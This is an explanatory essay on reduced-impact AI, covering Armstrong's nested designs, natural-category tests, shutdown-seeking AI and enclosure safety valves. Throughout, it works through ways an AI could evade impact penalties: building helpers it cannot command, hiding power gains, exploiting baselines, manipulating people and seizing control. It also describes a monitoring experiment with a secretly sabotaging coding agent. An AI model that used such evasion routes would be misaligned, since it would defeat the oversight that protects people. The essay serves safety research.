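Dewey suggested letting the AI learn normally and introducing the one false fact only when it makes a prediction. This makes the AI irrational in a different way, because it gathers information in the real world but acts as if the false fact were true. Suppose the false fact is that the president died, and that the death would have caused a nuclear war. The AI visits a flower show, hears that roses grow badly in southern Quebec, and sends advice about the region's farms to whoever would rule America after such a war.

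Either AI might be perfectly safe in the world it imagines. Alice, too, is motivated to have a low impact only in a world without Bob, and nobody can predict what that motive will make it do when Bob is present.

### Teaching a subagent what low impact means

Armstrong and Levinstein's last proposal returns to nested agents. Alice stays inside and, still assuming that Bob is off, works out general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world". It then builds another agent, a subagent, with these concepts written into its code. The subagent doesn't have to pretend that it is alone, so it can go out, meet Bob's subagent, and physically aim the laser.

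In the original nested design, the master's penalty covered the worlds where its disciple ran. Alice's penalty covers only worlds where Bob is off, but Alice's subagent will nearly always work in worlds where Bob is on. The concepts therefore have to carry over to worlds the penalty does not cover.

Alice assumes the other AI is off, so a rule like "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" counts as perfectly safe. This is a problem because Alice then has no reason to prefer a better rule.

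*The president didn't die* shows how such a rule could arise without malice. Suppose the vice president is a warmonger, and a well-behaved AI plans to launch a coup if the vice president ever takes power. An AI that takes the president's death for granted can shorten this plan to "launch a coup on 2 April". The two plans are equivalent if the president dies, but the shorter one is a disaster if the president lives. Forbidding rules that mention the president wouldn't help, because the AI could refer to newspaper headlines instead.

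The war rule seems artificial, but it is hard to say why. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate the same difficulty. An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the second predicts that the next new emerald will be blue. Worlds without Bob are like the emeralds already seen, because in those worlds "low impact" and "low impact unless Bob is on" give the same results.

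Calling grue a clumsy combination of two colours doesn't help, because green can also be defined as a combination. If "bleen" means the reverse of grue, blue if observed and green if not, then green means grue if observed and bleen if not. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a page hosted by the University of Notre Dame, describes another reply, that reliable predictions need natural properties and that grue is unnatural because it depends on observation.

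Armstrong tried to make this precise in *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, which uses a version of grue that depends on the time. He argues that what counts as natural depends on the world and on the evidence people expect to find. On Earth, people can see that something is green without knowing the time, but they need to know the time to tell whether it is currently grue. On an imaginary planet where green suns always shine and a blue sun rises and sets, diamonds would regularly change from green to blue, and grue would be an everyday word.

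*Grue, bleen and natural categories* turns this into a test. Let Y mean that Bob is on, let Z be the category in question, such as a war, and let E be the evidence. The test looks at

log [P(Y and Z | E) × P(not Y and not Z | E) / (P(Y and not Z | E) × P(not Y and Z | E))].

Z is natural if this number stays nearly the same whatever the evidence is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Bob is on and, independently, a 10% chance of war. For the category "war", the fraction inside the brackets is 1, and it stays at 1 after news unrelated to Bob raises the probability of war to 90%. For the category "war if Bob is on, peace if Bob is off", the same news changes the fraction from 1/81 to 81, so the test correctly identifies this category as the strange one.

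With real evidence, no category passes the test perfectly, because somebody may write a sentence that links the colour of an object to the time of day. Armstrong saw no principled way to choose a threshold for passing. A category that is nearly always natural but occasionally switches to something else would also get a good score. Armstrong added a condition to rule out such mixtures but wasn't certain that it worked. A powerful AI could also change what counts as natural, for instance by smashing clocks and hiding everything in boxes, so the test has to use evidence that the AI can't affect.

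*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015) applies the test to the laser. Alice must write its subagent's goals in terms of natural variables, and turning Bob on or off must not make any of their values more than 100 times more or less likely. Seeing Bob's robot wander past would be nearly impossible if Bob were off, so the subagent's goals can't refer to that event, and the subagent has no reason to behave differently when it sees the robot. Armstrong also weakened the laser so that aiming it correctly makes an asteroid strike only about ten times less likely, which keeps "the asteroid hits the Earth" within the limit.

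Alice does nothing if it can't write a suitable subagent, and if the concept carries over too cautiously, the subagent does very little. Armstrong regarded both as graceful failures. The dangerous failure occurs when an unnatural variable slips through, because the subagent's behaviour is then undefined.

Readers found serious problems with this design. One argued that a subagent which has to decide in the same way whether Bob is on or off can't use Bob's absence as its reason for thinking that aiming is harmless. Armstrong replied that he was trying to extend both motives, aiming correctly and having a low impact, to a situation in which they conflict. Another reader proposed the goal of building a further agent with a certain fixed code. The goal never mentions Bob, but the code could start a war if Bob is on. Armstrong thought the test would exclude this goal, because a war would be evidence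 of the agent's existence only if Bob was on. The reader pointed out that the test would then also exclude "send the correct coordinate", since a successful shot is evidence of a correct coordinate only if Bob is on.

Armstrong accepted this and fell back on "the asteroid hits the Earth". The safeguard then depends mostly on the factor of 100, which would let the chance of a nuclear war rise from 0.1% to 10%. A limit of 2 would be safer, but it would forbid deflecting the asteroid unless the designers exempted success, as in the stock example. The discussion ended without a solution, and one participant thought this "might be the fatal flaw".

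*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong later co-authored, defines the general problem as safely extending a concept from one context to a broader one, and argues that AI alignment requires solving it. If so, a reduced-impact AI that has to act in an unfamiliar world still faces the hard part of alignment. But it needs to extend only one concept instead of a whole set of values, which may be much easier.

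Naiff and Goel suggest learning that concept from people's judgements. An AI would first learn how the world works, and a separate classifier would then learn from human ratings which outcomes count as high-impact. Training the classifier separately would leave the AI's model of the world unchanged, so it wouldn't distort the concept. However, the AI might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Human ratings would probably rule out the war rule, since people know that a war is a large impact whether or not Bob is on, but human judgement would again be supplying what the formula was meant to provide.

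### Giving the AI a mathematical problem instead

In a 2017 comment on Armstrong's announcement of his paper with Levinstein, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the asteroid problem needs a reduced-impact AI. If people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the equations to a safe mathematical oracle, which can solve them without being told that the asteroid exists. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, even "the correct x-coordinate" can be dangerous, because the AI may find an unintended way for the number to affect the world.

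This is a strong objection to the example. Armstrong had answered a similar complaint, that ordinary software could aim the laser, by saying that the example illustrated an idea that might later become more general. But Kosoy's objection also applies beyond the example. It implies that tasks people can state completely in mathematics don't require a reduced-impact AI, and that an exempted answer is hardest to trust on the tasks they can't state this way. Choosing a stock or a medical treatment is in the second group, because nobody has equations for the stock market or a whole patient.

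Even in the first group, the oracle has to be sound. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats mathematical software as a limited kind of oracle and warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in it to manipulate the user. With the laser, people can at least run the coordinates through the model themselves before firing.

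## Can the AI escape the penalty through other agents?

A rule about what an AI does may not cover the actions of a subagent, which is another agent that the AI builds or sets in motion. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong called this the core failure of many ideas for AI control. An AI told to achieve something using only a certain number of computer cycles can use those cycles to create a second AI with the same goal and no limit. An oracle can stay in its box, as instructed, while planning an unboxed copy of itself. An AI that willingly shuts down after its task has no reason to make its subagents do the same, so switching off the original may achieve little.

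One reader pointed out that creating subagents is hard, since people are fairly powerful minds and still struggle to build an AI that shares their goals. Armstrong replied that people would be much better at it if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. Designers could hide an AI's source code from it, but a world where people have built one AI contains plenty of tools for building others.

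### What counts as a subagent

Designers can't ban subagents, because nobody knows how to define one. Armstrong asks whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or an idea that spreads through the population. Objects can also be ambiguous, since a pile of rocks with water running through it could be either conceptual art or a slow computer.

His best attempt defined subagents as things that plan and react. Such a thing would divert a meteor heading for Earth, for example. But an AI that had to avoid building subagents could build helpers that ignored meteors and did everything else. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he observed that any imperfect definition gives the AI a reason to build something just outside it. Suppose a rule says that the AI's influence must disappear if the AI stops running. The AI could build powerful helpers that would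 undo their work if it stopped running, but that could control the world for as long as it kept running.

The same post tries to define subagents by how much information they process. In its example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and a voice will announce the right door after the AI goes to sleep. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while a robot that listens succeeds every time. But if a guard blocks the doors, a robot with a neutron bomb needs to process less information than one that must talk its way past. Armstrong thought this definition would probably fail, and the guard example shows one reason why, since a very simple machine can do a great deal of harm.

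*Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) instead looks for things that are important for predicting the future, based on Armstrong's earlier reasoning that a superintelligent AI is the most valuable thing to know about. An AI could try to confuse this test by making its behaviour depend on the position of every atom in the solar system, so that every atom became important. Armstrong proposed checking whether the atoms would still matter if the AI were absent. A commenter remarked that the test defines powerful things rather than agents. Detecting power may be more useful for reducing impact, since a takeover by a mindless machine would be just as bad.

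Reduced-impact methods generally allow an AI to create subagents but are meant to stop it from having much influence through them. Whether they succeed depends on whose influence the penalty measures.

### A helper that the agent can't command

Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals, but it measures only the agent's own abilities. Armstrong's 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how a helper can get around the penalty.

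A robot in a gridworld earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is for a robot to step on a red button. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attainable value for that goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, when the robot is eight squares from the red button, and 0.90 when it is one square away. The short route to the blue button takes nine moves and passes beside the red one, so a robot that takes it is penalized for an increase of 0.47. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot takes a 28-move route that stays at least eight squares from the red button.

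The robot can also assemble a helper from nearby parts. It programs the helper to take the short route and then stays where it is. The penalty depends on what the robot could achieve if it started pursuing the red button. The robot is still eight squares away, so that value stays at 0.43 and the penalty is zero. If the helper takes five turns to build, the blue button is worth 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23, compared with 0.05 by the long route. Building a helper is better than taking the long route as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

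This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the robot could shout "go south" to a helper beside the red button, the robot's own attainable value would rise to 0.90, so it fixes the helper's program before giving it legs.

Designers could try adding the helper's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to identify the helper and decide what a machine with a fixed program "could" do. Armstrong compares such a machine to a boulder that the robot has set rolling towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south.

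In this example the helper gains nothing by passing the red button, but *Appendix*, an earlier post in the same series, describes a helper that gains a great deal. A long corridor is lined with devices that permanently give any robot the power to teleport, and a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. The penalised robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest device. If it builds a helper, the helper walks straight into a device. A commenter asked how the robot would earn its reward if it had to reach the blue button in person. Armstrong answered that the helper could suitably cripple the robot and then carry it there.

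### Which penalties fail

With the never-acted baseline, the helper can gain the ability to press the red button, but it still can't press it without raising the penalty. If the button lay across the helper's path, the robot could pursue the auxiliary goal just by waiting for the helper to step on it, so the robot's attainable value would rise, and the penalty with it. This restriction can be weak. If the auxiliary goal counted only visits lasting an odd number of turns, the helper could cross the button without raising the penalty by pausing there for one extra turn.

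The one-step baseline does worse, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The robot only has to avoid a penalty while it builds the helper. It programs the helper to wait for two turns and then do anything. During those two turns, the robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so the penalty stays at zero. After that, the robot does nothing forever, so it incurs no penalty whatever the helper does.

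The usual fix for delayed effects is to simulate several later turns, but this helps only in some cases. If the simulated robot follows a different policy from the real one, the helper can behave well whenever the robot follows the simulated policy and do as it likes otherwise. If both the simulated and the real robot do nothing, the helper can't tell the two cases apart. It then has to respect the same limits as under the never-acted baseline, at least for as long as the simulations run.

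Penalties on lost ability are harder to escape. Suppose the robot starts 15 moves from the red button and the helper has no legs, so the robot has to give up its own legs. Its attainable value falls from 0.21 to zero, and it is penalized for the loss. The helper could make up for this by going to the red button, but the button works only once, so the value would fall to zero afterwards. The robot can avoid the loss only by building a helper that obeys it.

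| What the penalty counts | One-step baseline | Never-acted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | fails | holds |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | fails | holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | fails | mostly fails |

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it still works with the never-acted baseline. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, to protect off switches, but a helper mostly defeats that part of the penalty. Penalizing both gains and losses makes the helper's job harder but not impossible. The helper has to stay ready to press the red button on request, but always take exactly eight turns to reach it. Armstrong compares this arrangement to carrying very little cash while keeping a bank card.

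With thousands of auxiliary goals, a helper would have to satisfy thousands of such conditions at once. Armstrong still expected a very capable agent to manage this, since he had found ways around some penalties himself. The helper also only has to make the penalty lower than it would be if the agent did the work itself, not bring it to zero.

The penalty has this flaw even without helpers. If the robot could disable its own ability to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever becoming able to step on it. Any penalty on what an agent could do later is vulnerable to an agent that restricts its own later choices.

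### Replies and a repair

Turner, commenting on *Appendix*, considered this problem the main open challenge in measuring impact, but thought it lay in the design of the measure, not in specifying values. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* was less optimistic about simple formulas. Deleting the baseline from the penalty would prevent it from concealing helpers, but would also give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula can't distinguish people from helpers. The commenter expected a robust penalty to need something like the complicated rules people use to decide who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a red herring.

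One fix from 2020 uses the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power mostly to do its task better, and if that task is also the auxiliary goal, it can't get better at one without getting better at the other.

But the agent can still use a helper to hide the gain. Suppose the agent needs ten more turns to build one. It programs the helper to wait one turn before starting work if it is finished on time, and to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. Either way, the helper starts work after eleven turns. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn therefore have the same value, and building has no penalty. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing, which also has no penalty under the one-step baseline.

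So far, this is only an argument about what a clever agent could do. Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds contained no parts for building a helper, so their agents' good results aren't evidence against the argument.

### What the nested design catches

The nested design compares whole futures instead of abilities, so it counts what a helper does. In the example with four kinds of future, the disciple could build an equally reliable helper to seize the world in its place. R would still be 1.978, because the helper would exist only if X=1.

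The gridworld trick also fails against the nested design. It relies on the helper behaving well in an imagined case where the robot pursues the red button. In the nested design, the imagined case is one where the disciple never ran, so it contains no helper for the disciple to program. The master also doesn't need a definition of "subagent". Similarly, Armstrong thought in 2015 that his detection test was the most promising way to control subagents, because a surviving subagent is a trace of the AI that built it.

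This protection covers only the part of the future that R records. In one of Armstrong's definitions in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, R records an event only if a traveller moving freely from the start of the experiment to that event would age more than two hours. Travellers age very little at nearly the speed of light, so a commenter asked whether an AI could stay outside the recorded region indefinitely by travelling that fast. A probe could do this while it kept moving away at that speed, but it would enter the region almost as soon as it slowed down to build anything.

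A dormant helper is a more ordinary danger. In the 2013 box, the bomb destroys any helper left inside, and one that had got out would be part of the recorded future. But if R used a list of variables such as air pressure and stock prices, a helper that stayed inactive would change none of them, and the master would be penalised only for what it expected the helper to do later. Armstrong worried in 2015 that it would be bad if subagents still existed when the definition of influence turned out to have holes.

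The protection also makes R much harder to calculate. Two robots on a grid of 100 squares have up to 10,000 arrangements, and a penalty on ability needs one value per auxiliary goal for each arrangement. Comparing complete histories would involve up to 10⁴⁰ possibilities for ten steps.

Relative reachability with the never-acted baseline is a possible compromise. A program can calculate it in small worlds, and Armstrong's argument suggests that the AI can't use helpers to escape the penalty. But it doesn't penalize gains in power, and the baseline can encourage offsetting.

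### When something else would do the job anyway

An agent may also escape the penalty because of another agent that is already in the baseline. Arbital credits Armstrong with first noticing this problem. Two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each AI reasons that the world would be almost the same without it, so it counts its own impact as almost zero, however large their joint impact is.

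An AI could create this situation itself. While doing one task, it might build a backup that helped it without changing the result. By the next task, each would have the other as a replacement, so neither would be penalised for much.

People can be the replacement too, if they respond to a failed start by switching the machine on again. As the earlier nested example showed, a restart that happens nine times out of ten removes nine-tenths of R. The effect on the master's choice is less gradual. Suppose that the replacement runs the same program and that its paperclip counts towards u:

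| Chance of a replacement if X=0 | Score of modest program | Score of world-seizing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | −1.48 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.9749 | 0.9751 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

The master prefers the modest program until the replacement is about 99% reliable. Above that threshold, it prefers to take over the world because doing so slightly increases the chance of getting a paperclip.

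A backup with a different program could be worse. If a second AI would certainly seize the world whenever the disciple failed to start, then a disciple that seized the world would match the baseline and have an R of zero, while the modest disciple would have an R of 1.978 because it did not take over.

A second AI doesn't cause this problem if it runs regardless of X. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* asked what would happen if people needed another AI within the 50 years before the detection test. Armstrong answered that if the second AI was independent of the first, the effects of X should remain undetectable whatever the second one did. If people would run the second AI only after learning that the first had worked, they would have to learn this through the exempted output channel alone. A backup AI isn't independent of the first, because it is designed to start if the first one doesn't.

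One remedy is to make restarts less likely, which Armstrong's *Humans get different counterfactuals* does by adding a chance event. But failed starts then really happen about one time in a hundred, so he warns against using this method if a failure would be extremely dangerous, for instance because it unleashed an unsafe AI.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest another remedy, which is to adapt the method in Armstrong's post *Acausal trade barriers* (2015). The method subtracts from an AI's goal the score it would expect if it had never been switched on:

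u′ = u − E(u | X=0).

Armstrong designed this to stop two AIs from cooperating without contact. One values paperclips and the other staples, and each can make either ten of what the other values or one of what it values itself. Because they reason identically, both would normally make ten for the other. But each would receive those ten items even if it had never been switched on itself, so the subtraction reduces that gain to about zero. The one item an AI makes for itself still counts, so each makes that instead.

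Armstrong and Levinstein don't work out the adaptation, but the paperclip example suggests how it could help. If the replacement runs the same program 99% of the time, it removes 99% of R, and the subtraction removes 99% of the gain in u. The modest program then scores 0.0047 and the world-seizing one −0.0148, a hundredth of their scores without a replacement, so the modest program wins again. If a replacement is certain, however, every program scores zero and the master has no reason to prefer any of them. The method also doesn't help with a backup whose program is already fixed, because it then subtracts the same amount from every plan.

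### Small effects that add up

Many AIs could each have a low impact but together change the world a great deal. The reckless plan from earlier moves one percentage point of probability from steady growth to an AI takeover. If 49 AIs did this one after another, the chance of a takeover would rise from 0.1% to 49.1%. With the sum of differences as the penalty, each AI would have an R of only 0.02, because each would count its predecessors' effects as part of the baseline.

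The likelihood ratio helps even less with a long series of reckless AIs. The first raises the average ratio by about 0.1, but the tenth raises it by only 0.0013, because a takeover is no longer rare by then. Using a new master for each task removes the incentive to prepare for later tasks, but it doesn't stop the risk of takeover from accumulating.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. *Utility vs Probability*, a post by Armstrong that they cite, explains how to do this without giving an AI false beliefs. Doubling all of an AI's scores in worlds where an event happens has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of that event. Multiplying those scores by zero makes the AI act as though the event were impossible, even if it is 99% sure the event will happen.

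If each of the 49 AIs ignored the worlds in which the others ran, the tenth would be penalised as heavily as the first. None would have a reason to contribute to a plan that worked only if the others joined in. But the penalty on each would still be small, so indifference wouldn't stop them from separately making the same small change. Indifferent AIs can have a large joint impact, and the design in which Alice and Bob each supply one coordinate for the laser depends on this.

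Indifference is also difficult to set up if an AI can influence the event. Suppose Alice's scores are multiplied by zero when Bob is on, and a modest plan scores 0.88 when Bob is off, so Alice has a reason to switch Bob off. The designers can add a constant to the scores for worlds where Bob is on, so that both cases have the same expected value, but the right constant depends on Alice's probability estimates. That constant may also become wrong if something else happens first. In Armstrong's example, an AI is indifferent to how a coin lands until somebody it dislikes bets on the result. The designers would need a separate constant for every such earlier event that could happen.

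Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch for one problem. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more reasons it is unsafe, which may be before it is safe. Indifference also needs a definite event for each AI to ignore. Designers can provide such an event for every AI they build, such as its activation signal, but they have no such signal for a helper that an AI builds by itself.

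## What happens when the AI is more capable than its designers expected?

With most goals, an AI that is more capable than its designers expected is also more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world.

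Armstrong expected the nested design to fail safely instead. A master that is cleverer than planned foresees more consequences of any program it might write, which raises R until the empty program scores highest. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because R compares two forecasts rather than scoring an outcome. But Armstrong's claim also holds only under certain conditions.

### When the modest plan stops winning

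In the earlier example with four kinds of future, the modest disciple has an expected u of 0.49 and an R of 0.02. The world-seizing disciple has an expected u of about 0.49995 and an R of 1.978, and an empty program scores 0. The modest disciple beats the empty program if the weight μ on R is below 0.49/0.02, or 24.5. It beats the world-seizing disciple if μ is above 0.00995/1.958, or about 0.005. The designers can therefore be wrong about μ by a factor of thousands and still get a modest disciple that makes a paperclip.

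Now suppose the master can foresee that news of the experiment will spread. Armstrong excluded this from the thought experiment, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that people might report and discuss the fact that an AI had done something, which might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. Suppose news of a paperclip would always lead to futures that would not otherwise happen. The modest disciple succeeds 98% of the time, so its forecast overlaps with the baseline by only 2%, and R is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96. If μ is 1, as in Armstrong's version, and the takeover's R stays at 1.978, the modest program scores −1.47 and the takeover −1.48. The master therefore writes an empty program, as Armstrong predicted.

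But no other weight would make the master choose the modest program either. To beat the empty program, it needs μ to be below 0.25, and to beat the takeover, it needs μ to be above 0.55. The range of workable weights shrinks as the master foresees more:

| R of the modest program | Weights at which the master chooses it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 to 24.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 to 2.45 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.49 |
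| 1.9 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| 1.96 | none |

Whether the master fails safely depends on μ, the weight the designers started with. With μ at 0.1, the original master chooses the modest program, but a master that foresees an R of 1.9 chooses the takeover, by 0.302 to 0.300. The empty program beats the takeover only if μ is above about 0.253. Extra foresight can make the master dangerous if μ is below that value, but at worst makes it useless if μ is higher.

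Overman and Bayati prove a more general version of this condition for their rule, which subtracts a weighted penalty from an agent's rating of each action. The rule never selects a harmful action if the weight is at least the largest gain any action could offer over the safe default, divided by the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Here, that threshold is about 0.5/1.978, which is again 0.253.

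The guarantee depends on every harmful action having a substantial penalty, and a cleverer AI may find one that doesn't. If the master thought of a way to seize the world with an R of only 0.3, that program would score 0.2 with μ at 1, and the master would prefer it to an empty program. The safe weight would rise to about 1.67. Armstrong assumes that the master gets better at forecasting the effects of the programs it already had in mind, but a cleverer master would also think of new programs. Arbital warns that some of these may have effects the penalty was not designed to catch.

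### Turning the dial

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to choose μ by starting very high, so that the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. Designers might lower μ a million times with no result, then skip the safe range on the next step and get dangerous behaviour. In many cases, there may be no safe range.

The news example shows the second problem. As μ falls from 100, the master keeps writing empty programs until μ reaches about 0.253, and then it writes the world-seizing program. Lowering μ in smaller steps doesn't help, because no value of μ makes the master write a program between these two extremes.

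If a safe range exists, designers could still miss it by lowering μ in steps that are too large. If the range were 0.13 to 0.26, for example, designers who lowered μ by 1 at a time would skip it, going from 1 to 0. If they lowered μ by 10% at a time, μ would land in the range at least six times.

Designers also don't need to know the right value of μ, as long as they know roughly how much more impact a catastrophe has than a useful plan. Suppose a takeover has ten times the R of a modest plan and twice its expected u. As μ falls, the modest plan becomes worthwhile at a value nine times higher than the one at which the AI starts to prefer the takeover. Designers who lower μ by 10% at a time therefore have about 20 steps in which to notice that the AI is working and stop lowering it. News removes this margin because it raises the modest plan's R to 99% of the takeover's.

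Armstrong's average likelihood ratio has no upper limit, but it might still barely distinguish a takeover from the modest program. If, without the AI, the futures created by the news had been as unlikely as a takeover, the ratio would be about 960 for the modest program and 980 for the takeover.

Designers may also struggle to tell why an AI does nothing. The weight μ may be too high, or the AI may have foreseen so much that no weight is safe. Lowering μ is the right response if the weight is too high, but could be disastrous otherwise. The designers could tell the difference if the master reported its estimate of R for a harmless sample program, but the report would give the master another way to influence people.

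Overman and Bayati avoid some of this guesswork by adjusting the weight according to the harm that actually occurs. In one experiment, ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the work of a stronger coding agent, which had secret instructions to sabotage its most thorough solution about half the time. Without a penalty, the agent's sabotaged work was used in 55% of tasks. With a target of 5%, that rate fell to 5.0%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 29% to 14.3%. Always choosing the safe default would have solved 12%.

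This is encouraging evidence that weaker models can restrain a stronger one. But the researchers knew which solutions contained sabotage, and the designers of a very capable AI might not.

### When every action gets the same penalty

A penalty may also work on a weak AI but stop working once the AI understands the world better. Arbital gives the example of a penalty on the number of things an AI affects. During training, the AI might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things. Later it might learn that every action affects everything, as in Armstrong's garden plant example.

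Suppose an AI's model contains 100 variables, μ is 0.01, and R counts the variables that a plan affects. These figures are invented:

| Plan | Expected u | R in the simple model | Score | R in the better model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −1 |
| Make a paperclip | 0.98 | 3 | 0.95 | 100 | −0.02 |
| Take over the world | 0.9999 | 90 | 0.0999 | 100 | −0.0001 |

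With the better model, the takeover scores highest whatever the penalty's weight, because every plan has the same penalty. The AI would pass every test during training and become dangerous afterwards. Arbital adds that it might become dangerous only once it was too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

Doing nothing scores best in the news example but not here, because the news left R at zero for the empty program, while the better model also raises R for doing nothing. An AI that foresees too much will fail safely only if doing nothing still has a low penalty.

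The nested design has an advantage here because an empty program never starts, so the disciple adds nothing to R however clever the master is. With Armstrong's activation wire, an AI that decides to do nothing is still running, while in the baseline it never started. If it foresees that investigators will detect the difference, doing nothing also has a large penalty. If the penalty is the sum of differences, every plan could reach the maximum of 2, and the takeover would then score best. A self-counterfactual AI can avoid this if the baseline contains the same machine running with its outputs set to the null action, because doing nothing then matches the baseline exactly.

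Armstrong's penalties count only predictable effects, so they don't reach their maximum just because everything affects everything else. But this protection also weakens as the AI's forecasts improve. In the earlier hurricane example, an AI that was nearly certain about the other events could predict most of the effect of its own action. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI's limits make their method easier to use, because those limits help separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

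Yudkowsky worries that an AI might spend all its effort on tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. Arbital warns that this problem may also appear late, because an AI might start to consider such unlikely scenarios only once it is superhuman. The AI would then be useless for its task but might still act.

Few things are connected in a gridworld, so good behaviour there is poor evidence that a penalty will work in a much richer model.

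### An AI whose first goal is to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes another nested arrangement that is meant to fail safely, with one enclosure inside another instead of one AI writing another. The AI's first goal is to be shut down, and its second is to do useful work for people, with whom it communicates through a restricted channel such as text messages. The off switch is between the two enclosures. The designers make the outer enclosure as strong as they can, but deliberately make the inner one weak enough that any worrying capability would let the AI escape it.

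An AI that can't leave the inner enclosure can't reach the switch, so its best option is to do the useful work. An AI capable enough to leave switches itself off. An AI with an ordinary goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't finish its task if it is off, and if it is dangerously capable, it may also be able to do so.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) described an early form of this idea in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They showed that a mathematically ideal agent that maximises reward treats being switched off as receiving zero reward from then on. The agent therefore avoids being switched off if all its other rewards are positive, and tries to be switched off if they are all negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward can reverse its preference. For instance, an agent that would receive 0.6 at every step prefers to keep running, but after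 the subtraction it would receive −0.4 and prefer to stop.

Martin and colleagues suggested using an agent's desire to stop as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops an AI once it becomes dangerous. Designers usually have to specify the condition that triggers a tripwire, and a clever AI might get around it. An agent that wants to stop would need no such condition, because it would stop as soon as it was competent enough. Martin and colleagues left open how to give the agent a safe way to stop.

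*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) added a way to get useful work from an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People shut it down in return for completed tasks, and it can't shut itself down unless it develops a dangerous capability. For example, designers who worry about hacking could put the off switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open.

They also argue that a goal of shutting down is less likely than other goals to lead to endless precautions such as recounting paperclips, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking that it is off. It may still take precautions beforehand, especially if it expects that a failed attempt would prevent it from trying again.

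The best-known objection is that the AI might manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI meant to make cute pictures of animals that makes disturbing ones instead. They reply that the designers could switch it off and try again with a version that gains less from misbehaving. This is a good answer if the first misbehaviour is mild. But a capable AI might expect a serious threat to get it switched off faster than an unpleasant picture would, and if this led to a disaster that killed the designers, they couldn't learn from it and try again.

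### What could go wrong with the off switch

Conitzer raises many objections to his own proposal. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first build other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. It might also delay its shutdown while it makes the world more favourable to its plan. If its goal is only to press the button, it may find a way to do so without being shut down, so he suggests that the goal should be to shut itself down by pressing the button.

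Training might not give the AI the intended goal. An AI that has learned to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown to finish the useful work, perhaps by making major changes in the world. Conitzer also worries about an AI that serves people well for years and finds a way out of its inner enclosure once they can no longer do without it. He therefore suggests that an AI should find the way out either immediately or never.

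He then lists four conditions that would together guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of capability:

- a lower level must be enough to get out of the inner enclosure;
- people must test an AI between these two levels before they try a stronger one;
- that AI must leave immediately and press the button; and
- people must then stop building stronger AIs.

If these assumptions hold, nobody will build a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will already have shut itself down and people will have stopped. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and gives the argument mainly to show how hard the arrangement is to make foolproof.

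Conitzer considers impact penalties a useful addition, because they could help ensure that an AI that leaves the inner enclosure presses the button and does nothing else. Arbital similarly treats harmless shutdown as a special case of low impact. This case should be easier than curing cancer or deflecting an asteroid, because the designers want the AI only to switch itself off, so they don't need to exempt a useful result from the penalty. But they still need a measure of impact that works on an AI clever enough to escape the enclosure.

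Designers could also combine the two approaches the other way round, by making a low-impact task the AI's second goal. The penalty would then limit the AI's effects while it worked, and the off switch would give it something harmless to do if it became too capable.

### What designers have to judge in advance

Each design replaces the need to predict exactly how capable an AI will be with other judgements:

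| Design | What the designers have to get right |
|---|---|
| Nested master and disciple | Every catastrophe has a large R, and μ is high enough that a takeover scores less than an empty program |
| Self-counterfactual AI | The same conditions on R and μ, and R stays low if the AI runs but does nothing |
| Conitzer's enclosures | Every dangerous capability opens the inner enclosure before it can do harm, capability rises gradually, and the AI pursues the intended goal |

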